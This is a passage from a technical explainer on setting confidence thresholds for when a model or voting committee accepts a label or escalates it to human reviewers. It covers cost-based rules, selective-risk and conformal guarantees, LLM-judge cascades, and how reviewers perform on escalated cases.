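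The threshold depends on the reviewers' error rate as much as on the price of a review. If reviews cost $5 and reviewers were wrong 7% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.88, and the platform should accept unanimous votes. The relevant error rate is the one on the posts sent to reviewers, which may be harder than average.

### Chow's rule

This way of setting a threshold goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 pattern recognition paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Under Chow's rule, the classifier rejects an item (gives no answer) if the highest posterior among the possible answers is below a fixed threshold. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* also credits Chow with the version that puts a price on errors. The platform's rule is the same if the price of a rejection includes the reviewer's mistakes, which makes it $8 in the example rather than $5.

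Chow proved that no other rule gives a better trade-off between errors and rejections, but the proof assumes that the posteriors are exactly right. If a classifier is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, a single threshold accepts too many items from the overconfident class and rejects too many from the underconfident one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) therefore gives each class its own threshold. It reports a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold.

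Fumera and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each class on images of farmland near Feltwell in England, where two classifiers identified the crop or soil in each pixel. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels they used to measure accuracy. A single threshold is the case in which all the class thresholds are equal, so separate thresholds would score at least as well on those pixels if the search worked properly.

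The platform can run into the same problem. In the earlier example of voters who recognise 80% of rule-breaking posts but only 60% of allowed ones, a 7–2 vote should get a confidence of 0.56 for "banned" and 0.77 for "allowed". A platform that gave both votes 0.67 would escalate both at a 75% threshold, although it should accept the "allowed" vote. It could lower the threshold for "allowed", or keep one threshold and correct the posteriors with a separate reliability table for each label. Correcting the posteriors is better because the corrected values stay valid when prices change.

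Reviewers may also be better at some posts than others, in which case *e* in the platform's formula varies from post to post. If the committee is 80% likely to be right about a post and the reviewer 82%, a $5 review isn't worth buying, even though 80% is far below the usual threshold of 0.92. Researchers who study "learning to defer" train classifiers that can pass items to a human expert; Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) are early examples.

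### A separate threshold for each answer

Even with perfect posteriors, the two labels need different thresholds if their mistakes have different costs. Let *F* be the cost of banning an allowed post (a false positive) and *M* the cost of leaving up a post that breaks the rule (a false negative). If reviewers err equally often on both kinds of post, the platform should accept a ban when its posterior is at least

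[(1 − *e*)*F* − *r*] / [(1 − *e*)*F* + *eM*]

Swapping *F* and *M* gives the threshold for "allowed". When the two costs are equal, both formulas reduce to 1 − *r*/*L* − *e*.

Suppose a wrongful ban costs $20, because the author can appeal, and a missed violation costs $100. If a review costs $5 and reviewers make errors 3% of the time, the confidence threshold is 0.64 for banning a post and 0.94 for allowing it. The correlated committee could then ban a post without review on a vote of 7–2 or better, but every post it voted to allow would go to a reviewer, even if the vote was 9–0.

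### When a few objections are enough

Different thresholds sometimes take the form of a veto, which lets a minority of voters block an answer. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested a veto on feedback for 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models commented on the programs and also judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the comments from six of the models.

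The judges leaned heavily towards approval. Most recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones, so an "invalid" vote is much stronger evidence than a "valid" vote. If a judge approves 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, a "valid" vote multiplies the odds that a comment is valid by only 1.28, while an "invalid" vote multiplies the odds that it is invalid by 6.25, which is enough to outweigh seven "valid" votes.

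Jain and colleagues found that four objections out of fourteen was the best cut-off for rejecting a comment. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a simple majority, and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones. It was also hardly affected by missing votes, which were common because the judges often returned answers in the wrong format.

The veto was meant to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid. After the researchers repaired many of the missing votes, its largest error across the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a simple majority. They chose the cut-off of four using the human labels, so the 2.8 may be optimistic. More importantly, an estimated share can be accurate while many individual verdicts are wrong. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, and among 1,000 comments the rule would wrongly approve about 52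 and wrongly reject about 42. These mistakes nearly cancel in the total.

The veto helps much less with decisions about individual comments. It lowers the share of invalid comments among the accepted ones from 7.5% to about 5.5%, and only about 36% of the comments it rejects are invalid. If the judges erred independently at the rates above, a comment with exactly four objections would have a 91% chance of being invalid. Shared errors probably explain much of the difference, since more than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all fourteen judges. Vetoed comments are therefore good candidates for review, but poor ones for automatic rejection unless accepting an invalid comment does about twice as much harm as rejecting a valid one.

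### Buying another vote

Besides accepting an answer or escalating it, the platform can ask another voter. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the theory of such decisions in the 1940s with his sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the tester updates the ratio between the probabilities of all the data so far under the two hypotheses. The tester stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit, and otherwise collects another observation. To keep both error rates near 8%, the limits are about 0.92/0.08 = 11.5 and its inverse.

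For independent voters with a competence of 0.7, each vote multiplies or divides the ratio by 7/3. The ratio first passes the upper limit at a margin of three, where it reaches 12.7, so the platform would ask one voter at a time until one label leads by three votes. This takes 6.4 votes on average and is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90.1% for a fixed committee of nine. The test uses fewer votes on posts that look easy and more on close ones.

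If votes are cheap, the platform should wait for a larger lead. Suppose each vote costs 10 cents and a wrong label still costs $100. The cheapest lead to wait for is then seven votes, which takes about 17 votes on average. Votes and mistakes together cost about $2 per post, so an $8 review is never worthwhile.

Further votes are worth less when errors are correlated, because a vote has value only if it could change what the platform does, and votes that repeat the same errors seldom justify a change. The correlated committee needs 17 unanimous votes to reach a posterior of 0.92, compared with three for the independent one. Suppose nine correlated voters have agreed and the platform buys eight more votes before deciding. All eight agree with the first nine 73% of the time, and the platform can then accept the label at an average cost of $7.83 instead of paying $8 for escalation. Averaged over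 all outcomes, the eight votes save about 13 cents but cost 80 cents. By comparison, when independent voters are split 5–3, a single additional vote saves about 45 cents.

Even unlimited free votes would only reduce the average cost of those unanimous posts from $8 to about $5.90, because the voters' shared errors would remain.

The effect also appears on real questions with Kota's three market-settling models, whose errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. Weighting the three votes by the models' stated confidence gave 83.43% accuracy, compared with 82.42% for the best model alone. At $100 per error, the one-percentage-point gain from two additional models is worth about $1 per question. Kota also reports that none of the multi-model arrangements could correct the answers to 14% of the questions, and on those a human arbitrator is more useful than another vote from a similar model.

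### A trial in content moderation

Bachar and colleagues at Zefr, a company that checks online content for advertisers, estimated the costs of errors and reviews in a moderation system. They based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error on the business they expected to lose when customers noticed mistakes. A review cost about 64% as much as an error.

Each language model labelled a post "yes", "no", "inconclusive" because evidence was missing, or "inconclusive" because the policy had a gap. A second, much simpler model then estimated the probability that the label was correct. Its inputs were the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence and any "inconclusive" label. Bachar and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the threshold, and tested the system on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages.

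For GPT-4o mini on the texts, the reported cost was $38, 71% less than the $132 for the best simple confidence measure, and reviews fell from 331 to 148. Costs on the texts fell by 36% and 41% for two other models. On videos, they fell by 41% for GPT-4o mini and 32% for GPT-4o, but there were no savings for some of the open-weight models.

These percentages depend on an unusual cost formula:

cost = *L* × accepted errors + (*r* − *L*) × escalated errors + *r* × escalated correct labels

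The formula adds *L* for each error that the system accepts and subtracts *L* for each error that it escalates. Catching an error therefore lowers the total by 2*L*, before the cost of the review. Under ordinary expected cost and with perfect reviewers, the threshold would be 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, because a review that costs 0.64*L* is worthwhile only when the label is more likely wrong than right. The formula's minimum is at 1 − 0.64/2 = 0.68.

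The published costs and accuracy scores imply that the GPT-4o mini system caught roughly 100 to 105 of the 150 errors in the test. Its 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors, and it missed 45 to 50 errors, so its total cost without the credit is equivalent to 140–145 errors. This is about 43% less than for the simple confidence measure, but only 3–7% less than for accepting every label. The second model clearly chose better posts to review, but it is much less certain that the reviews were worth their price.

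Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the content and the expertise of the reviewer. Their formula also assumes that reviewers are always right, so reviewer errors would reduce the savings further.

### Do language models escalate when the costs require it?

A platform could tell a language model what errors and reviews cost and let it decide when to ask a human, instead of calculating a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on such decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether lenders would approve loans, whether people would call a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

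The correct answer in these tests was whatever the human had decided, so the reviewer could not be wrong and the best threshold is 1 − *r*/*L*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when confidence is calibrated, and that a constant bias in confidence has the same effect as moving the threshold. For example, a model that is ten points overconfident acts on predictions whose reliability is up to ten points below the threshold.

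Most prompts stated how reliable a simple rule was for that kind of case, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a high credit score. This was meant to separate a model's caution from its estimate of its own accuracy. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of the time. Without any information about costs, this was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two models it was above 100%, meaning that the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong, because no costs had been given, but a platform that swapped one model for another could greatly change its number of reviews without intending to.

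In another test, the prompt set the cost of a wrong action at four times the cost of escalating, which makes 75% the right confidence threshold for acting. The table shows how often two models made the cheaper choice.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

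Both models did best when they were given the costs and allowed to reason, but GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly about one time in eight. The prompt contained the information they needed, and the correct decision required only a multiplication and a comparison.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of that calculation. Its decisions became almost perfect at six cost ratios, including on the film task, which was not in its training data. But when they removed the statement about accuracy, its decisions on the hotel and loan tasks were right only about 84% of the time, and 48–68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually as a figure between 75% and 85%.

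A few lines of ordinary code can compare a posterior with a threshold without error, so the platform gains little by training a model to do it. Estimating the posterior is the hard part, and the models' own estimates were poor. Across 304 combinations of model and type of case, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66%. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. A platform that let GPT-5-mini decide when to ask for a review would send some loan cases to review needlessly and accept too many errors on toxic comments.

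## Can the error rate of accepted answers be guaranteed?

A cost-based threshold is only as reliable as the posteriors it uses, and those can be wrong. Some organisations must also meet a fixed limit on errors, such as a contract that allows at most 5% of the labels accepted without review to be wrong. With enough labelled items, a platform can guarantee such a limit even if its committee's confidences are badly calibrated and its voters make the same mistakes.

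### Coverage and selective risk

Under a coverage guarantee, the system may return a set of more than one candidate answer, and the set must contain the correct one at least, say, 95% of the time. A guarantee on selective risk limits the error rate among the single answers that the system accepts. Confusingly, research on selective prediction uses "coverage" to mean the acceptance rate.

Suppose the platform returns one label when its nine voters are unanimous and both labels otherwise. It accepts the single labels and sends the other posts to reviewers. With a competence of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.39, 1,000 posts would turn out like this:

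| Labels returned | Posts | Correct label in the set |
|---|---|---|
| One (9–0 votes) | 359 | 319 (89%) |
| Both (all other votes) | 641 | 641 (100%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 (96%) |

Coverage is 96%, yet 11% of the accepted labels are wrong. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so these sets raise the average without making the single labels more reliable. If a fraction *s* of items get a single label, 95% coverage guarantees only that at most 5%/*s* of those labels are wrong, a limit of about 14% here.

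### Testing thresholds from strict to lenient

To guarantee a selective risk below 5%, the platform can test its possible thresholds on a calibration set:

1. Before looking at the results, list the thresholds from strict to lenient.
2. At the first threshold, count the accepted items and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. If it is below 5%, move to the next threshold.
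4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The upper bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, allows for luck in the sample. At 95% confidence, it is the highest true error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few errors. If none of *m* accepted items is wrong, it equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*). The table shows how many accepted items the platform needs to certify three error rates at 95% confidence.

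| Errors found | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

These are counts of accepted items. A committee that accepts 36% of posts needs about 164 labelled posts to obtain 59 accepted ones.

With the smallest samples, a single error fails the test. A committee with a 1% error rate on accepted labels gets 59 in a row right, and so passes, only 55% of the time. With 208 accepted items, the test allows five errors, and the same committee passes 98% of the time.

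Although the procedure runs several tests, the chance of a false guarantee is at most 5%. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the error rate does not rise steadily as the threshold falls, though the procedure may then stop sooner than it needed to.

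The next table applies the test to the platform's two committees, using the results that 1,000 labelled posts would produce on average.

| Votes accepted | Independent: accepted, wrong | Upper bound | Correlation 0.39: accepted, wrong | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 only | 40, 0 | 7.2% | 359, 40 | 14.3% |
| 8–1 or better | 196, 0 | 1.5% | 554, 86 | 18.3% |
| 7–2 or better | 467, 4 | 1.9% | 714, 139 | 22.1% |
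| 6–3 or better | 755, 25 | 4.6% | 860, 197 | 25.4% |
| All | 1,000, 99 | 11.6% | 1,000, 263 | 28.7% |

With a 5% limit on the error rate, the independent committee can accept votes of 6–3 or better, about 75% of posts. But if the test began with unanimous votes, it would stop at once, because the 40 posts with unanimous votes are too few to certify the 5% limit even if the committee made no errors on them. The platform should therefore start the list of thresholds with one that accepts enough posts.

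The test cannot certify an error rate of 5% or less for the correlated committee at any threshold. With a 15% limit, the correlated committee's answers could be accepted when its vote is unanimous, which happens on 36% of posts, while all of the independent committee's answers could be accepted. The test is still valid when voters are correlated, because it counts errors in the committee's final labels whatever caused them, but correlation reduces the share of answers that can be accepted.

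### A cascade of judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) applies this test to language models that judge which of two texts is better. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators, and an acceptable chance of missing it.

The judges form a cascade that starts with Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model. If its confidence is below its threshold, the item goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If no judge's confidence reaches its threshold, the system gives no verdict, and a platform could send the item to a person.

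Each judge's confidence comes from a committee of "simulated annotators". The researchers prompt the same model five times, each time with five example judgments from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities it gives to each text. The judge's confidence is the higher average. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4's calibration error was 21.7 points when confidence was the model's ordinary output probability and 9.5 points with this method.

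Imitating real people accounts for only part of that improvement. When Jung and colleagues gave the example judgments random labels, the error was still only 11.3 points, so most of the improvement on that dataset seems to have come from varying the prompt and averaging the results.

They then tested the cascade on summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, and on chatbot answers, with a target of 85%. They repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data, using 500 calibration items each time and allowing a 10% chance of missing the target.

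| Method | Summaries: accepted | Target met | Chatbot answers: accepted | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every item | 100% | 0% of runs | 100% | 0% of runs |
| GPT-4, uncalibrated threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Cascade, uncalibrated threshold | 64.6% | 0% | 79.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

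The uncalibrated method treats the judge's confidence as the probability of being correct, so for a 90% target it accepts any item with a confidence of at least 0.9. The fourth method picks the most lenient threshold at which the calibration items met the target. The true error rate at that threshold is about as likely to be above the limit as below it, so the method failed in roughly half of the runs. Using the upper bound corrects this without greatly reducing the number of accepted items, although the last two rows also differ in their judges.

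The cascade used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of its accepted verdicts on chatbot answers. With five simulated annotators, it still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. With one annotator, it cost 34% less than GPT-4, and the acceptance rate fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

A guarantee of agreement with the human majority means less where people disagree with each other. In a follow-up with a 90% target, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on items the cascade accepted, compared with 82% on those it did not accept. A single person reviewing the unaccepted items will therefore often disagree with the majority too.

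### Later tests of the guarantee

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer judges on four datasets, using two cascades and an 85% target. The uncalibrated threshold met the target in at most 36% of runs, and never met it on two of the datasets.

The certified cascade did better but often met the target in fewer than the promised 90% of runs. With simulated annotators, it met the target in 37% to 91% of runs, reaching 90% in only two of the eight combinations of dataset and cascade. Jin and colleagues then trained a small neural network to rank the judge's verdicts by how likely people were to agree with them. This raised the share of runs that met the target in every combination, to between 43% and 95%, but again only two combinations reached 90%.

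They attribute the problem to confidences that do not rise steadily with human agreement. That explanation seems incomplete, since uneven confidences should make the test stop early rather than pass thresholds that are too lenient. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, cascades that used the judges' own output probabilities accepted 59% and 72% of items and never met the target. Failures should have been uncommon if the calibration and test items were alike and the procedure followed the theorem. A mismatch between the items, or a flaw in how the cascade set its several thresholds, would explain these results better.

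Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a cascade of two judges in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. JEV, a cheap decision model that returns probabilities without text, judges first and passes uncertain items to GPT-6. The threshold for passing items on may lower accuracy by at most two percentage points compared with using GPT-6 for everything. When the researchers set the threshold from the observed loss in accuracy, it exceeded this limit in 40–50% of simulated trials, however many labels they used. Setting it from a 95% confidence bound reduced that to about 5% with 96 labels, and choosing a separate threshold for each of the two datasets reduced it to 0.6%.

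They also fixed the whole procedure in advance and ran it on 570 new pairs of answers. JEV alone was right on 76.1%, while both GPT-6 and the cascade were right on 90.2%. The cascade sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. The two-point limit is relative to GPT-6, so a platform could not use it to determine how many accepted answers are wrong, which was nearly 10% in this test.

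A judge can also look for more evidence before abstaining. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a language model first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is uncertain, it searches the web and decides again, using a second threshold. The system marks any items that are still uncertain for human review, although the experiments did not include reviewers. On TriviaQA quiz questions, with a 20% error limit, one judge settled about 45% of items without a search.

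Using two thresholds makes the error rate harder to guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs for the one that accepts the most items, and some pairs will look safe by luck. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version, which divides the allowed chance of failure by the number of pairs. With 100 candidates for each threshold there are 10,000 pairs, and certifying a 5% error rate would take 238 accepted items without an error instead of 59. Testing the pairs in a fixed order avoids this increase.

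### Split conformal prediction

Coverage guarantees usually come from split conformal prediction. It gives each possible answer a score for how badly the answer fits the committee's output. For the platform, the score of a label could be the number of voters who rejected it. The method then has three steps:

1. For each of *n* calibration items, record the score of the correct answer.
2. Sort these scores and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the allowed failure rate. This is the cut-off.
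3. For a new item, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new item resembles the calibration items, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to fall in any position among their scores. With 999 calibration items and an *α* of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th lowest score, so the new item's correct answer has at least a 950/1,000, or 95%, chance of scoring at or below it.

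Among 999 posts, all nine voters on the platform's correlated committee would reject the correct label on about 40, and eight would reject it on about 47 more. The 950th-lowest score is therefore eight. Every label with at least one vote enters the set, so only a unanimous vote returns a single label, as in the first table. For independent voters the cut-off would be five, and only 5–4 votes would return both labels.

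The guarantee holds even if the score is poor. Random scores would also give 95% coverage, but the sets would be so large that almost every item would need a reviewer.

### Three models in a debate

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply this method to multiple-choice questions. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B to give a probability for each option. The models then saw one another's reasoning and revised their probabilities, three times in all. Their procedure, called Conformal Social Choice, averages the three models' probabilities and returns every option whose average is high enough. The system accepts an answer when only one option is returned, and sends the question to a person when several or none are.

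The main test covered eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. Half of the questions in each subject were used for calibration, which left 4,158 for testing. Coverage was close to the 95% target throughout, but single answers could be less reliable. On LogiQA, a separate test of logical reasoning, coverage before any discussion was 95.2%, but only 91.0% of the single answers were right.

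After the last round on MMLU-Pro, the three models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions. They had disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and 23.9% of those ended in agreement on a wrong answer. At the 5% setting, the method would have sent 81.9% of the 586 wrong agreements to a person, because it returned more than one option for them. It would also have sent 31.9% of the 3,434 correct agreements to a person for the same reason.

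Reviewers would receive about 1,575 unanimous answers, of which 480 were wrong. Of the roughly 2,445 unanimous answers not sent to reviewers, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers.

The results varied greatly by subject. In law, the method flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements but also 95.9% of the correct ones, and the average set contained seven of the ten options. In mathematics, it flagged only 4 of 35 wrong agreements, because the models were so accurate that single answers already gave nearly 95% coverage. A platform that wanted fewer than 5% errors among its accepted mathematics answers would have to test selective risk directly.

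Wang and colleagues also compared their method with simple thresholds on the same unanimous answers.

| An answer goes to a person if | Wrong agreements flagged | Correct agreements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The conformal set has more than one option | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| The highest average probability is below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| The highest average probability is below a fitted threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
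| The entropy of the probabilities is above a fitted threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The simple thresholds did about as well as conformal prediction, which adds a coverage guarantee and gives the reviewer a shortlist. The shortlist is useful when it cuts ten options to two or three. The platform would gain little from a shortlist because it uses only two labels, so any shortlist with more than one label contains both.

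The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, not to a system that stops as soon as one option remains, because every further round gives a question another chance to produce a single wrong answer. On LogiQA, single answers that first appeared before any discussion were right 91.0% of the time, while those that first appeared in the last two rounds were right about 81% of the time. The 81.9% describes the final round, and a system that stops early might already have accepted some of those wrong answers in an earlier round. Wang and colleagues suggest calibrating all the rounds together or using methods designed for repeated checks.

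### Requiring more votes for a consensus

A simpler approach is to raise the number of votes an answer needs to be accepted and measure the accuracy of the accepted answers. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) did this with repeated answers from one model. They call the accuracy of the consensus answers "trust" (one minus the selective risk) and the share of questions that reach a consensus "yield" (the acceptance rate).

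A stricter rule only removes answers, so it cannot raise the yield, which is the share of all questions that the committee answers correctly. It can raise trust if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In one experiment, Llama3-70B answered each multiplication problem 50 times without showing its work. Trust rose from 61% under the most lenient rule to 88% under the strictest.

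They also had a smaller model extract three facts from 500 heart-surgery reports. Trust rose from 94% to 98% for the heart's pumping capacity, from 85% to 94% for the severity of a narrowed mitral valve, and from 70% to 93% for the severity of a leaking one.

Requiring more agreement raises the error rate of accepted answers on questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, as does taking more votes. Suppose nine independent answers each have a 40% chance of being right, and all the wrong ones are the same. The majority answer is right 27% of the time, but when all nine agree, their answer is right only 2.5% of the time.

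The improvements in trust come without a statistical guarantee. The error rate a platform could guarantee depends on the yield, which Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues give only in charts. If 100 reports reached a consensus on the leaking valve and 7 were wrong, the upper bound on the error rate would be 12.8%. If 400 did and 28 were wrong, also 7%, the bound would be 9.5%. For the bound to hold, the platform would need to choose the voting rule, or the order in which it tests several rules, before seeing these results.

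### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees require the calibration items to resemble the future ones. Suppose a committee mislabels 2% of the easy posts it accepts and 15% of the hard ones. If 10% of the accepted posts in the calibration set are hard, the selective risk is 3.3%, and a large enough sample would certify it as below 5%. If the share of hard posts later rises to 40%, the selective risk becomes 7.2%, even though the committee has not changed. The selective risk therefore needs continued checks after deployment.

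A small mismatch between the calibration data and the answers being judged may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, with a slightly lower acceptance rate.

The test for selective risk also assumes that the calibration items are independent. The voters' errors can be correlated, but the items must not be near-copies. If 59 accepted posts are all reposts of the same joke, the committee has in effect passed only one test. The platform should remove duplicates or sample posts from many authors and dates.

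Both kinds of guarantee are averages, so they can hold even when the error rate in one language is high. A reliability table for all posts together has the same problem. To guarantee a limit for each language, the platform must test each language separately, and a 5% limit requires at least 59 accepted posts per language.

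## What happens after escalation, and how is the threshold kept accurate?

A limit on the error rate of accepted answers does not cover the cases sent to a human. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that an escalation rate does not measure how those cases turn out, so anyone testing such a system should test the human review too.

### Reviewers' accuracy on escalated items

Committees tend to escalate posts that are hard for people too. Suppose the platform's reviewers are wrong on 3% of all posts, but on only 2% of those the committee would accept. If the committee escalates 5% of posts, the reviewers must be wrong on 22% of them, because 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 22% = 3%. At the earlier prices of $100 per mistake and $5 per review, escalating a post then costs $27 on average instead of $8, and the threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.73.

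Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that people had very low accuracy when judging whether escalated photographs from Snapshot Serengeti contained an animal. On the photographs used to tune the system, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The system escalated about 1% of photographs. The researchers showed 80 of these to 198 online participants, who were right 58.4% of the time when they had no information about the model.

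The volunteers and the participants were different people, so the escalated photographs may not explain the whole drop. The researchers also chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, while it was right on 57.7% of all the escalated photographs. Adjusting for this difference would raise the participants' accuracy by only about one point.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that escalating a set of cases raises expected accuracy only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model on that set. The participants would barely have met this condition. Anyone who relied on the volunteers' 96.1% accuracy would have expected accuracy on the escalated photographs to rise by 38 points.

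Reviewers also disagree with one another. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two reviewers re-examined cases where at least one of two language models disagreed with a dataset's label. The reviewers gave the same verdict on 88% of 41 cases from one dataset and 83% of 100 from another. If they erred independently and equally often, each was wrong on about 7% of the first set and 9% of the second. If they tended to make the same mistakes, their error rates were higher.

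Asking more reviewers helps. In content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that the majority vote of three people scored 2.7 to 3.4 points higher than a single trained reviewer on F1, which combines the share of violations found with the share of flags that are right. But if the number of reviews is fixed, reviewing each post three times means covering a third as many posts.

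The mix of escalated posts can also affect how reviewers judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the images, but only 62% when they made up 90%. One possible reason is that people expect a more even mix and start to doubt a long run of identical answers. The researchers had removed the hardest images, and the difference in overall accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. They suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven. The platform's mix would be uneven if, for example, most escalated posts had a majority for "allowed".

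### Should reviewers see the committee's answer?

Reviewers who see the committee's answer may repeat its mistakes. When Bondi and colleagues showed participants only the model's prediction, a wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, while a correct one raised it by 5.1 points. Participants already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so correct predictions could help less. Accuracy was highest, at 61.9%, when participants learned only that the model had escalated the photograph.

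*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have led the radiologists to trust the suggestions more than they would trust a real system's.

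One human reader seems to influence another less strongly. In English breast screening, two people read each woman's mammograms, and some centres hide the first decision from the second reader. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) uses the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted further tests after a woman's first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. The centres may have differed in other ways, so hiding the decision may not explain the whole difference.

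AI assistance can also improve reviews. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people checking default judgment cases were 5.3 points more accurate, and faster, with an AI assistant. But a committee escalates a post when the committee's own answer is doubtful, so its advice is least reliable on the posts reviewers see.

Reviewers can also reject good advice. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human readers overruled an AI system on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged for further tests. Eighty of these cancers were found only after that screening. The readers had some reason for doubt, since the system had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's location.

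### Combining the two judgments

The platform can avoid this influence by asking the reviewer to answer first and then combining the two judgments. Suppose a reviewer who is right on 80% of such posts disagrees with a 9–0 vote from the committee whose errors have a correlation of 0.39. The vote gives odds of 8 to 1 for the committee's label, and the reviewer's answer gives odds of 4 to 1 against it. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the committee's, the committee's label is still right with probability 2/3. After a 7–2 vote, the reviewer's label would be right with probability 0.66.

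Always following the reviewer discards the information in the committee's answers. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a machine and an expert each have a different part of the evidence. Each is right half of the time, and so is any system that chooses between them, but a predictor that uses both parts is more accurate.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested a simple way to combine human and machine answers. They showed 171 neuroscience experts pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered results, and asked which was real and how confident they were. This gave 503 answers on 100 pairs. They also ran three Llama 2 models on the same pairs, taking the version whose wording was more predictable to each model as its answer and the size of the difference as its confidence.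 They then combined the answers with a logistic regression like the earlier one for the platform's nine voters, except that confident answers counted for more than hesitant ones.

The fitted weights reflect how accurate the experts and the models are and how informative their confidence is. To test the method on each pair, the researchers fitted the weights on the other 99.

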